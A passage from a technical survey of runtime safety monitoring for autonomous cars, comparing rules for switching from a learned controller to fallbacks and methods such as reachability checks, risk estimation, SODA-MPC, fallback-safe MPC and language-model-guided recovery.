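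Luo and colleagues doubt that reachability analysis alone is suitable for this decision. They consider existing methods too slow and inaccurate for time-critical systems in changing surroundings, and note that learned components make the calculation harder still. The F1/10 timings answer part of this objection, at least for a small car and a one-second horizon. Musau and colleagues also avoid analysing the neural network by holding its latest command fixed. This makes the check more cautious, so it raises an alarm even when the controller was about to brake. The two methods can work together. Luo and colleagues allow for a verification method that forces a switch regardless of the scores, although their experiments used only the scores.

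### One rainstorm under three rules

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a straight road when rain begins that is far heavier than any in its training data. The detector takes 0.97 seconds to raise an alarm, as in the CARLA tests. The fallback controller drives more slowly and brakes at 6 m/s² for anything in its path.

If the road is empty, the alarm rule switches after about a second, whether or not the rain affects the steering. The reachability rule doesn't switch while the learned controller steers straight. If the controller veers, the reachable set bends towards the edge of the road, and the manager switches when the set touches it.

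Under the score rule, the change in weather triggers a new calculation, possibly before the OOD alarm. Suppose the learned controller has a speed score of 0.9 and a collision likelihood of 0.1, while the fallback has a speed score of 0.6 and a collision likelihood of 0.02. Subtracting collision likelihood from speed score gives 0.80 for the learned controller and 0.58 for the fallback, so the learned controller continues. If it had crashed in half of the simulated runs in such rain, its total would be 0.40 and the manager would switch to the fallback.

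Now suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane 25 metres ahead just as the rain begins, and the learned controller doesn't brake.

| Rule | Empty road | Pedestrian 25 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | Switches after about 1 second | Switches with 11.5 m left; hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h |
| Reachable set, 1-second horizon | Switches only if the car steers towards the edge | Switches with 13.9 m left; hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h |
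| Reachable set, 2-second horizon | Switches only if the car steers towards the edge | Switches at once; stops about 9 m short |
| One-step score | Depends on how the controllers did in simulated rain | Makes the same choice as on the empty road |

The score rule makes the same choice in both cases because its description of the situation includes traffic density but not individual pedestrians' positions. The car stops in time if the rule switches to the fallback because of the rain, but the rule has no way to correct a failure to switch. The alarm rule would do much better if the rain had started ten seconds earlier, because the fallback would already be driving, at a lower speed, when the pedestrian appeared.

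A reachability check with a long enough horizon is the best of the three in this example. But the example assumes that the car's perception software has detected the pedestrian.

### When the obstacle list is wrong

Safety requires that $R \cap \Lambda = \emptyset$, where $R$ is the reachable set and $\Lambda$ is the real set of obstacles, but the manager can only check $R$ against the set of detected obstacles, $\hat\Lambda$. If heavy rain makes the detection network miss a pedestrian directly in front of the car, the pedestrian is in $\Lambda$ but not in $\hat\Lambda$. The check can then pass even though $R$ was computed correctly and the pedestrian is inside it.

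In the F1/10 experiments, the manager had access to the other cars' positions and velocities. Musau and colleagues studied errors in these values by replacing each number with an interval. Intervals help when perception places a pedestrian half a metre from the true position, but not when it misses the pedestrian entirely. If perception mistakes spray for an obstacle, the manager switches controllers unnecessarily.

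Rain can also make the reachable set wrong. On a slippery road, a car may slide into places that a dry-road model excludes, so the rectangles no longer enclose every possible position.

Widening all the margins soon leaves the learned controller in control much less often. Musau and colleagues measured how much of the time their learned controller, a camera network, kept control as they assumed larger errors in the constants of the car's motion model. When the car knew its exact position, the share dropped from 80% with no assumed error to 38% with an error of 45%. When the car had to estimate its position, the share dropped from 77% to 1.6%.

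It would help to build the obstacle list from a sensor that the learned controller doesn't use, such as lidar for a network that steers by camera, although heavy rain can degrade lidar too. The OOD alarm can also indicate that "no overlap" has become weak evidence, even though it can't locate the missing pedestrian. The manager could then slow the car until it can stop within the distance that its more reliable sensors cover.

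### Disagreement between two controllers

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, use a second controller as the monitor. Their main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they treated as a black box. Beside it they ran a neural network that also computed a steering angle from the forward camera, and they had trained this network on a selection from 420 hours of automated driving by 16 Teslas. When the two angles differ by more than a fixed threshold, the system notifies the driver, who may take over:

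$$|\delta_1 - \delta_2| > \theta.$$

The rule needs no training data from failures and no knowledge of how either controller works. Fridman and colleagues tested it on occasions when Autopilot had disengaged or the driver had taken over. It predicted 90.4% of those that human annotators considered tricky. This percentage applies to only one threshold, and a lower threshold would catch more problems but interrupt the driver more often.

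The experiment with photographs shows the method's weakness more clearly. Two networks trained on the same data classified the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-classification test set. They disagreed about 23.3% of the images. These disagreements included 57.6% of the main network's errors. In the other 42.4%, both networks gave the same wrong answer. The main network was right in more than a third of the disagreements. The method was still worthwhile, because if a human corrected every disputed image, the error rate would drop from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the human checked the same number of images at random.

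Shared mistakes are a particular worry with OOD input. Two steering networks trained only on dry roads may misread the same reflection on a wet road and steer the same way, so the rule may fail when the vehicle needs it most. A second controller that uses radar or a different method would be a better check.

Disagreement also doesn't show which controller is wrong. Fridman and colleagues leave that decision to the driver, but a car without a driver would have to trust one controller by default. Comparing the controllers also requires both to run all the time. Luo and colleagues switch off the idle controller to save computing power and energy, so their vehicle could not use this rule.

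### A running estimate of risk

The rules so far give a yes-or-no answer, whereas *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often an accident would occur if present conditions continued. The calculation starts from a bow-tie diagram, a tool from conventional safety engineering. Threats, such as an obstruction on the road, are on the left of the diagram. The event in which the vehicle loses control of the hazard is in the middle, and the consequences, such as a collision, are on the right. Barriers are placed along the paths between them. In the paper's CARLA example, the learned controller provides the first barriers and automatic emergency braking provides the last.

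The frequency of an accident is the frequency of the threat multiplied by the probability that every barrier fails:

$$R(\text{accident}\,|\,s) = R(\text{threat}\,|\,s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - P(b_i\,|\,s)\big).$$

$P(b_i|s)$ is the probability that barrier $i$ works in state $s$, which consists of the current faults, the environment and the outputs of the monitors. The state includes the OOD detector's output as a continuous number, so a score just below the alarm threshold still raises the estimated risk. Rain makes the emergency brake less likely to work, and a radar failure disables it. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how the method gets these probabilities from tables built on calibration data. The method then converts an accident rate $\lambda$ into the likelihood of an accident within time $t$, $1-e^{-\lambda t}$.

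Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets two obstructions a minute. In good weather, the learned controller fails to handle 5% of them and the emergency brake fails 2% of the time. The accident rate is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ a minute, or a 0.2% chance of an accident in the next minute. In heavy rain with a strong OOD signal, the failure probabilities might rise to 50% and 20%. The accident rate would then be 0.2 a minute, and the chance of an accident in the next minute would be 18%.

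The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently once $s$ is known. Hartsell and colleagues state this assumption, but it is a strong one. If the brake failed only on obstructions that the controller had also missed, the good-weather rate would be $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$ a minute, 20 times the first estimate. In the rain the same change would only double the rate. The estimate is therefore more sensitive to the assumption in good weather, when the estimated risk is lower.

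Calculating the risk adds 0.3 milliseconds to the monitors' running time. Over 600 simulated CARLA runs, Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between estimated risk and actual collisions, which supports the estimate. A switching rule also needs a risk limit, and the maximum acceptable rate that the method already assigns to each class of accident could serve as one. It also needs a risk estimate for the fallback, because a high risk is no reason to switch if the fallback would be in the same danger.

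### Several monitors at once

A car that runs several of these checks needs a rule for when they conflict. If any monitor can trigger the switch, false alarms become more common. Three independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless frames would together raise one on 14.3% of them. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut this to 0.7%.

Voting is still a poor choice here because the monitors detect different problems. For instance, an OOD detector misses a steering error made on familiar images, and a vote could overrule the only monitor that detected it.

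It makes more sense to rank the monitors by how soon they predict harm. A predicted collision within two seconds should cause a switch on its own, while an OOD alarm on an empty road leaves time to consult the scores. Luo and colleagues similarly give the forward switch priority by penalising frequent switching only when control is about to return to the learned controller, so a recent series of switches can't delay a necessary one. If something new happens during a calculation, the manager restarts it from the new situation. Maderbacher and colleagues have the manager switch first and investigate afterwards, so that a long proof never delays the safety controller.

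Developers can also require an alarm to persist for several frames. The failure monitor of Liang and colleagues raises roughly one false alert a second. Requiring three alerts in a row would reduce that to about one every 400 seconds and delay a true alert by a tenth of a second. This assumes that false alerts are independent, so the reduction would be smaller if they came in clusters.

The same requirement is much less useful for the β-VAE detector, which already combines 20 frames before it raises an alarm. A collision check shouldn't require repeated failures either. In the F1/10 car, the learned controller loses control after one failed check and regains it only after a run of successful ones.

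### Thresholds that adapt to traffic

A crowded junction may need a stricter threshold than an empty motorway, so a fixed threshold may not suit both. Some of the rules adjust automatically, because a faster car has a longer reachable set and the score rule takes traffic density as an input.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the threshold directly. Each action of the learned controller has a safety cost $c$, which rises as the car gets close to other vehicles. The trip has a total budget $B$ for these costs. If the car has spent $C_t$ by step $t$ of a trip with $T$ steps, the limit for the next action is

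$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g(d_t, \Delta_t).$$

The fraction divides the remaining budget evenly among the remaining steps, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when the traffic density $d_t$ is high or has just changed by a large amount $\Delta_t$. If the learned controller's action would have a cost above $\tau_t$, the manager replaces that action with a safer one.

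A budget of 10 for 100 steps allows 0.1 per step at the start. If the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit drops to 0.04, and dense traffic with $g = 0.5$ halves it to 0.02. The limit rises if the car has used little of its budget. A car that has used only 1 after 50 steps may now use 0.18 per step, and a car with 5 left at the final step may use it all on one action. This is hard to justify on a road, because driving carefully in the first half of a trip doesn't protect a pedestrian in the second. The traffic adjustment doesn't depend on the budget, so a developer could keep the adjustment and drop the budget.

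Tomashevskiy tested the method in four simple simulated settings: merging, motorway driving, an intersection and a racetrack. The average collision rate was 8.2% for the learned controller alone and 0.7% with the method. The comparison doesn't include a version with a fixed threshold, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from adapting the threshold and how much from simply blocking dangerous actions. The theory also assumes that a safe enough alternative action always exists, which is false for a car in an inevitable collision state.

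In the merging test with mild changes in traffic, the paper reports that the unprotected controller had a collision rate of 0.1231 ± 0.046 and a minimum distance to other vehicles of 12.31 ± 0.046. These two unrelated quantities share the same digits in other rows too, which suggests an error in at least one of the tables.

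## Choosing a fallback that fits the cause of the alarm

A switching rule decides when the learned controller gives up control, and a fallback controller then has to drive. A vehicle with only one fallback uses it whatever caused the alarm. If there are several, the decision manager can pick one that still works in the conditions that triggered the alarm, such as rain, glare or an unfamiliar street.

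### From slowing down to stopping in lane

Ranked from the smallest loss of performance to the largest, the main options are:

| Fallback | What must still work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same controller at lower speed | Camera, network and brakes | The network steers wrongly at any speed |
| Controller that uses other sensors | Radar or lidar, and a controller built for it | The same weather degrades both sensors |
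| Rule-based driving stack | Object detection, localisation and usually a map | Detection misses an object, or the map is out of date |
| Cautious planner | Positions of nearby road users and a correct limit on their speed | Crowded streets, where no safe path remains |
| Pulling over | Steering, and a view of the roadside and the lanes to cross | There is no free space, or no view of it |
| Stopping in lane | Brakes, wheel-speed sensors and enough steering to stay in lane | Fast traffic behind, junctions, level crossings |

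Driving more slowly is the mildest response. Halving the speed from 50 to 25 km/h cuts the braking distance from 16 metres to 4, which can make up for a camera network that detects obstacles late. Slowing down doesn't correct a wrong steering angle, which eventually takes the car off the road at any speed.

A rule-based stack is a staged pipeline whose planner follows written rules, so only its perception networks can receive OOD input. It helps when the learned controller makes poor decisions from a clear image, but both the stack and the learned controller may fail when the image itself is the problem. A cautious planner avoids every place other road users could reach instead of predicting what they will do, but it still has to detect them.

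Pulling over and stopping in lane both lead to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it can't continue its trip. Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place, but it requires more working equipment because the car has to find a free space and check the lanes it crosses. A car that has lost its cameras may only be able to stop in its lane. Stopping there isn't always safest, since a stationary car in a motorway lane may be in more danger than a slow one with a poor camera image.

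### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables both a component and its backup. For example, if a learned controller and the rule-based stack that backs it up both use the front camera to find the lane, spray covering that camera will make both lose the lane, and switching between them offers no protection.

The shared part can also be a sensor mounting or a software module. Hodge and colleagues list faults inside the vehicle that can make its data differ from the training data, such as a mounting that degrades and vibrates, or a module that reports the temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. A fallback that uses the same temperature reading to judge the risk of ice would repeat the error.

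Developers can look for common causes by listing every sensor, software module and physical assumption that a fallback needs, then crossing out those that a given condition could undermine. In heavy rain, an emergency stop can still rely on the brakes and wheel-speed sensors, but not on a dry road. If the braking rate drops from 6 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from 16 to 24 metres. The manoeuvre still works, but the decision manager has to start it earlier.

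In the CARLA experiments of Ramakrishna et al. and Luo et al., the safety controller is the autopilot, which reads the positions of roads, cars and pedestrians directly from the simulator. Simulated rain can ruin the camera image but can't affect these data, so the experiments avoid common-cause failure in a way that no real car can. They test the alarm and the switch well, but are poor evidence of how well a fallback would drive in the rain.

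A later experiment gives some idea of how much such perfect information helps. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a recovery system for simulated cars that normally relies on its own perception software. When the simulator's true data replaced that software's output, the share of routes the car completed successfully rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. The gap could be wider in a test that deliberately blinds the sensors.

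### Matching the fallback to the cause

If weather or a fault has spoiled a measurement, the fallback needs a different sensor. If the image is clear but shows a kind of road missing from the training data, the fallback can keep using the camera but should replace the learned decisions. If a pedestrian behaves strangely in plain view, only the prediction of that pedestrian's path is suspect. The pairings below are illustrations, not test results.

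| Attributed cause | Suitable fallback | Unsuitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Radar-based controller at low speed | Second controller that steers by the same camera |
| Glare | Controller that uses lidar or radar | Pulling over across a lane that only the dazzled camera covers |
| Unfamiliar road | Rule-based stack at lower speed | Controller that follows an outdated map |
| Odd pedestrian behaviour | Cautious planner | Different sensor with the same path prediction |
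| Unknown | Slowing down, then stopping if the alarm persists | Any fallback that depends on a part the manager can't check |

Errors in the detector's attribution matter more when they lead to an unsuitable fallback. A manager that mistakes glare for rain still switches to radar, which is suitable for both, but if it mistakes a dirty lens for an unfamiliar road, it keeps using the dirty lens.

A fallback that works under every plausible cause is a sensible choice, even if another would suit the most likely cause better. Suppose the detector assigns a 70% probability to an unfamiliar road and 30% to a dirty lens. A rule-based stack that relies on a camera would drive better on the unfamiliar road but would be useless with a dirty lens. A slower radar-based controller might handle both. If the car has no such controller, stopping may be better than a 30% chance of driving without a usable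 camera.

### Planning around everywhere a pedestrian could go

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents a fallback for one cause of alarm, a pedestrian whose behaviour differs from the training data. The method, SODA-MPC, uses model predictive control (MPC), which computes the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, subject to constraints such as avoiding collisions, applies the first few and then computes a new sequence.

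1. The car observes the pedestrian's position and passes the last 14 positions to ten small neural networks. Each network predicts the next position.
2. The detector measures how much the ten predictions differ. It computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and takes $\rho = \|\Sigma\|_2$, the variance in the direction in which the predictions are most spread out.
3. If $\rho$ is at or below a threshold $C$, the planner trusts the average prediction $s_\tau$ and requires $g(x_\tau, s_\tau) \le 0$ at every future step $\tau$. Here $x_\tau$ is the car's state, and the function $g$ is positive when the car comes too close.
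4. If $\rho$ exceeds $C$, the planner ignores the predictions. It requires $g(x_\tau, \mathcal{R}_\tau) \le 0$ instead, where $\mathcal{R}_\tau$ is the pedestrian's reachable set at an assumed top speed of 4.5 metres per second.
5. The car applies five commands, which takes 0.21 seconds, and the cycle starts again.

The networks agree on familiar movements because they all learned from similar examples, and they tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. To set $C$, Contreras and colleagues computed $\rho$ for 100 calibration examples and took the 97th smallest value. An ordinary observation then has about a 4% chance ($1 - 97/101$) of triggering the fallback.

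The test scenario is a pedestrian crossing on a simulated road 7.2 metres wide. The car starts at 10 metres per second and tries to reach a point 70 metres ahead. In ten runs, the pedestrian follows a recorded crossing. In ten others, which the researchers call insurance fraud, the pedestrian walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs straight at the car at top speed.

| Planner | Ordinary pedestrian | Pedestrian who runs at the car |
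|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Passes the pedestrian in 70% of runs | Collides |
| SODA-MPC | Passes in 60% | No collisions |
| Reachable sets only | Avoids collisions but never reaches its goal | No collisions |

The researchers also tested SPDE, an existing method that puts a safety margin around each predicted position. It performed as well as SODA-MPC with ordinary pedestrians but failed to avoid collisions in the fraud runs, because its margin was calibrated on normal behaviour.

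The planner that uses only reachable sets makes poor progress because the reachable set of a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road covers the road's full width after 0.8 seconds. A car that can't get past before then has to stop or back away. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may be too cautious in crowded places, where several reachable sets would overlap.

The detector caught 91.3% of the OOD observations, and all the misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed behaviour. Checks ran every 0.21 seconds, so the switch came about half a second after the change. At the test speeds, the car and the pedestrian can get about 7 metres closer in that time. The simulated car had room for this and could also reverse at up to 20 metres per second with no traffic behind it, which isn't an option on a busy street.

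The fallback needs the pedestrian's position, so it suits alarms caused by odd behaviour but not those caused by heavy rain. The assumed maximum speed must also be correct. A cyclist can exceed 4.5 metres per second and would then leave the supposedly complete set.

Contreras and colleagues also applied their detector to Trajectron++, a large model that predicts the paths of many road users at once, using recorded traffic. The detector flagged 91.7% of the trajectories in which they had made a pedestrian run at the car, but also 13.9% of ordinary ones. The recorded car didn't respond to the alarms, so this test didn't evaluate the fallback.

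In ordinary driving, SODA-MPC's constraint in step 3 keeps the car away from predicted positions but doesn't require it to stay where the planner in step 4 could find a safe path. When the alarm comes, the car may already be too close for the planner to find one.

### Keeping a recovery plan available at all times

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) criticises earlier designs for assuming that a safe fallback always exists. In its example, a delivery drone whose camera network fails could land, but it might be over a busy road. To keep a safe fallback available, the paper's method restricts the vehicle before any alarm.

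In normal conditions, their method uses a camera network's estimate $\hat{x}$ of the full state $x$. When perception fails, it uses only a fallback measurement $y$, such as speed from the wheels, which it assumes is always accurate. This addresses common-cause failure because the fallback is not allowed to use any output of the failed network.

A recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a set of safe states that the vehicle can stay in indefinitely using $y$ alone. For the drone, it contains the states in which the drone has landed away from the road. At every step the planner computes two plans, a normal plan $u$ and a fallback plan $u^F$, that satisfy

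$$\mathcal{R}_k(\hat{x}_t, u^F) \subseteq \mathcal{X} \;\; (k = 0,\dots,T), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1}(\hat{x}_t, u^F) \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R, \qquad u_t(\hat{x}_t) = u^F_t(y_t).$$

The set $\mathcal{R}_k$ contains every state the vehicle could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given wind or other disturbances and a limited error in $\hat{x}$. The first condition keeps all these states inside the safe region $\mathcal{X}$. The second requires the plan to end in the recovery set. The third makes the next command the same in both plans, so if an alarm comes one step later, the vehicle has already carried out the first step of its recovery.

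In an invented example, a car on a straight road has 0.8 metres of lane to spare on each side. Its camera network may misjudge its sideways position by 0.3 metres and its heading by 2 degrees. If the camera fails, the car brakes at 6 m/s² with its wheels straight. From 50 km/h, it would travel 16 metres and drift up to 0.56 metres sideways. Adding the position error gives 0.86 metres, enough to take the car out of its lane. To satisfy the constraint, the planner would therefore limit the car to about 47 km/h, even on a clear day.

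The developer chooses the permitted error. A tighter limit allows faster normal driving but triggers the fallback more often. With a limit of 1 degree instead of 2, the same car could drive at about 67 km/h, but it would have to start the fallback whenever the heading error exceeded 1 degree.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle never leaves the safe region if the planner has a solution at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first estimate whose error exceeds the limit. The second condition is very hard to meet, given that the β-VAE detector took nearly a second to respond.

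Since no detector is perfect, they also derive a probabilistic guarantee. They collect practice trips in which perception fails and note the detector's score at the first failure of each. From these scores $\mathcal{A}$ they choose an alarm threshold for which

$$P(\text{safe trip}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} - \mathrm{TV}.$$

The developer sets $\delta$, the tolerated risk. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures on real trips differ from those in practice runs, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With 50 recorded failures, $\delta = 0.05$ and TV = 0, the guarantee is 93%.

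The guarantee falls far short of what road traffic needs. To get below one unsafe trip in a million from the formula alone, a developer would need about a million recorded failures, although fewer would be enough if perception failures could be shown to be rare. TV is a larger problem. It is zero if the practice trips come from the same conditions as the real ones, so the guarantee suits a car entering a rainy city for which its developers have run trials. For a condition that nobody anticipated, TV is unknown and the guarantee may be worthless.

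The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and the fallback was to brake to a stop using only wheel speed. Without protection, the aircraft ran off the runway in each of 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The researchers then calibrated the detector on 100 runs in mixed weather and tested it on 900 more. With the total permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft did not leave the runway in any test run. More than 80% of the runs that ended in an emergency stop would otherwise have failed.

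In a second simulation, a drone had to cross a road while its planner kept a landing spot within reach. The drone slowed down on the near side and crossed only once the planner had found a way to reach the far side even without a camera. With a comparison planner that looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, the drone flew normally until the failure and then came down in the road. A car could likewise wait at a level crossing until it had a plan for clearing the tracks without its camera.

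Neither test involved a road vehicle. Stopping is a simpler fallback on an empty runway than in traffic, where a stopped car's safety depends on the drivers behind it. The method also can't return the vehicle to normal control once the fallback has started.

### Asking a language model which fallback to use

SODA-MPC and fallback-safe MPC both require developers to decide in advance what the fallback should do about a given failure. Hazards that depend on what an object means are hard to cover in advance. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that could land accurately on a burning building. The camera network's output about the landing pad may be correct, so a check of its accuracy raises no alarm.

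Their system, AESOP, has a fast stage that notices unusual scenes and a slow stage that decides what to do about them. The fast stage converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar scenes close together. It compares the current embedding $e_t$ with the stored embeddings $e_i$ of earlier, uneventful trips:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^{\top} e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

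The fraction is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A high score $s$ therefore means that even the most similar stored scene is quite different from the current one. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the slow stage starts. A model describes the camera image in words, and a large language model uses the description to choose between continuing normally and steering towards one of several prepared recovery regions, such as another landing site.

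The fast stage can run 20 times a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots. Sinha and colleagues report that this is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet, which took about 18 seconds. They also found that the fast stage, with a language model of only about 120 million parameters, detected anomalies better than GPT-4 did with step-by-step reasoning.

A car can't drive on for many seconds without a decision, so the planner accounts for the delay. It assumes the decision will arrive within $K$ time steps. Once the fast stage raises the alarm, the planner keeps every recovery plan feasible for that long, as well as the option of continuing normally. For example, suppose a car at 50 km/h sees a strange object 60 metres ahead. It needs 16 metres to stop, so it can hold that speed for at most 3.2 seconds and still stop before the object. If the decision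 may take 5 seconds, the car can travel at no more than about 37 km/h while it waits to be sure of stopping in time.

This design makes false alarms less disruptive than they are under a rule that switches controllers after every alarm. An alarm restricts the car's plans for a few seconds, and normal driving continues if the language model classifies the scene as harmless. A wrong classification is still dangerous, because the planner can guarantee that a recovery region is within reach but not that the model will choose it when necessary.

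Sinha and colleagues flew AESOP on a quadrotor, in simulation and in reality, in a task resembling drone delivery. Their experiments included road vehicles only in the CARLA simulator, where they recreated failures that automated cars have had on real roads.

### Checking recovery manoeuvres before use

The recovery system in *AutoAgent0* gives the language model a larger choice of manoeuvres and checks the result before the car moves. It doesn't need an OOD alarm. An existing driving network proposes several paths, and a rule-based checker scores each for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria. The car follows the best path that passes. If none does, recovery begins:

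1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives pictures from the front camera, the reasons for the rejections and a list of available manoeuvres. The full list has 15, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, passing an obstacle in the next lane and making a three-point turn.
2. The model chooses a manoeuvre. Ordinary software then generates several versions, with different speeds or distances.
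3. The checker scores these paths in the same way as the original ones, and the car takes the best that passes.
4. If all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to a limit of three calls.
5. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes with unusual hazards, and a driving network called SparseDriveV2. The ablation results show how much depends on a good choice of fallback:

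| Response when no proposed path passes | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| No checker; the network drives alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random choice of manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Full recovery system | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Choosing randomly from the available manoeuvres was worse than braking on both measures, so a wider range of fallbacks helps only if the decision manager can choose sensibly among them. The full system completed the most routes but had nearly three times as many collisions as braking, because a car that tries to get around an obstacle has more opportunities to hit something.

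*AutoAgent0* also compares its system with an adaptation of AESOP on 160 of the routes. SparseDriveV2 completed 63.8% of them alone and 48.8% with the adapted AESOP, which intervened often and could choose only between normal driving and stopping. With the larger set of manoeuvres, the adapted AESOP reached 61.3%, compared with 83.8% for *AutoAgent0*'s system. The comparison is weak evidence against AESOP because each route had only one run and the developers of a competing system adapted AESOP to a task it wasn't designed for.

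The design removes some shared causes of failure but not all. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the checker's object list also uses lidar, so the checker can reject a path towards a pedestrian whom SparseDriveV2 has missed. But the model that chooses the manoeuvre takes its view of the scene from the front camera. In glare, it might repeatedly pick an unsuitable manoeuvre until the car runs out of attempts and brakes.

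Timing is a more immediate obstacle. With Anthropic's Opus 5 as the vision-language model, a recovery request typically took 4.18 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 58 metres. The simulator was paused during each request, so the tests don't show that the car would be safe while it waited. AESOP's planning constraint deals with this kind of delay, and a road version of the recovery system would need something similar.

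If no other manoeuvre passes the checker, the car brakes as a last resort, whether or not the braking path would pass. *AutoAgent0* states that this manoeuvre doesn't carry the same assurance as a checked one. Braking may well be the best option left, but it could stop the car on a level crossing or directly in front of a lorry. Fallback-safe MPC avoids this by checking the emergency plan at every step of normal driving, which lowers the car's speed.

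## Carrying out the switch and handing control back

When the decision manager chooses a fallback controller, the car may be going too fast for that controller to handle, or the controller may not be ready to drive. Switching without checking for these problems can cause an accident.

### The changeover

In Luo and colleagues' CARLA vehicle, the learned controller reaches speeds that the autopilot can't always handle, so switching controllers instantly could make the car unstable. Their switching routine therefore first changes the command, for example by lowering the speed. Suppose a fallback is safe up to 30 km/h and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Braking gently at 3 m/s² would slow it to 30 km/h in 1.9 seconds over 21 metres. Braking hard at 6 m/s² would halve the time and distance, but a driver close behind may not react in time.

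The fallback also has to update its internal state before it takes over. Luo and colleagues leave one controller idle while the other drives, but many controllers depend on information from earlier moments. A PID controller, for instance, corrects an error using the error's present size, accumulated sum and rate of change, and after being idle it has no useful sum. The routine therefore starts the idle controller in shadow mode, in which it receives sensor data and computes commands that don't reach the wheels. The controller takes over when this warm-up is complete.

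Luo and colleagues don't report how long the warm-up takes, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. The outgoing controller drives during the warm-up. This is harmless when the car is returning to normal driving, because the outgoing controller is the fallback. When the car is switching to the fallback, the learned controller is still driving, using the images that triggered the alarm. A car should therefore keep at least its emergency stop warmed up at all times.

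Running two complete controllers all the time also has drawbacks. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured them in 2019 on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale car with a webcam and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Each of its two controllers alone needed about 80 milliseconds to turn an image into a command. Running both and combining their outputs took 130 milliseconds on average and could heat the computer past 70°C, the temperature at which it slows down. The researchers calculated the car's top speed from the distance in which it must react before a turn, 0.09 metres on their track. Dividing that distance by the two computing times gives limits of 1.1 and 0.7 metres per second, so adding the second controller reduced the permissible speed by more than a third.

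### Blending two controllers

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran both controllers because they wanted to avoid sudden changes of command. Their dynamic-weighted simplex strategy allows the weights in the Simplex formula to take any value between 0 and 1:

$$\theta = W\,\theta_{\text{learned}} + (1-W)\,\theta_{\text{vision}}.$$

A version of DAVE-II that also receives the car's speed computes $\theta_{\text{learned}}$. Conventional image processing computes $\theta_{\text{vision}}$ by detecting the lane's edges. It steers straight ahead if it detects both edges, steers 30 degrees away from the edge if it detects only one, and stops the car if it detects neither.

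Suppose the network steers 18 degrees to the right in a right-hand bend and the vision-based controller steers 30. A complete switch would turn the wheels another 12 degrees in one step. With $W = 0.8$, the car steers $0.8 \times 18 + 0.2 \times 30 = 20.4$ degrees, only 2.4 degrees more than the network's command.

The car learned $W$ by Q-learning, a form of trial and error that fills in a table with the expected long-term reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here the state consists of the current weights, the speed and the two steering commands. At each step the car can raise $W$ by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone, and it has the same three options for its speed, which makes nine actions. The reward is

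$$r = v\,(1-d),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $d$ measures how far the car has strayed. It is 0 if the camera image shows both edges of the lane, 0.5 if it shows one, and a large number if it shows none. Driving at 0.4 metres per second in the middle of the lane therefore earns more than driving at 0.6 near the edge (0.4 against 0.3). After each step, the car corrects its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.1\,\big[\,r + 0.4\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

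The term in brackets is the action's value as judged after it was taken, including the best prospects in the next state $s'$, minus the old estimate. The discount factor of 0.4 makes the car favor immediate rewards, since a reward three steps away counts for only 6% of its value.

After five training runs of 1,000 steps, $W$ settled at about 0.95 on straights, 0.85 just before curves and 0.80 in them. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that, at about 0.4 metres per second, the blended controller left the track 60% less often than the network alone. At 0.65 metres per second, the fastest setting, it left the track three times in ten laps. In the curves alone, the network had left the track eight times at that speed and the vision-based controller ten times.

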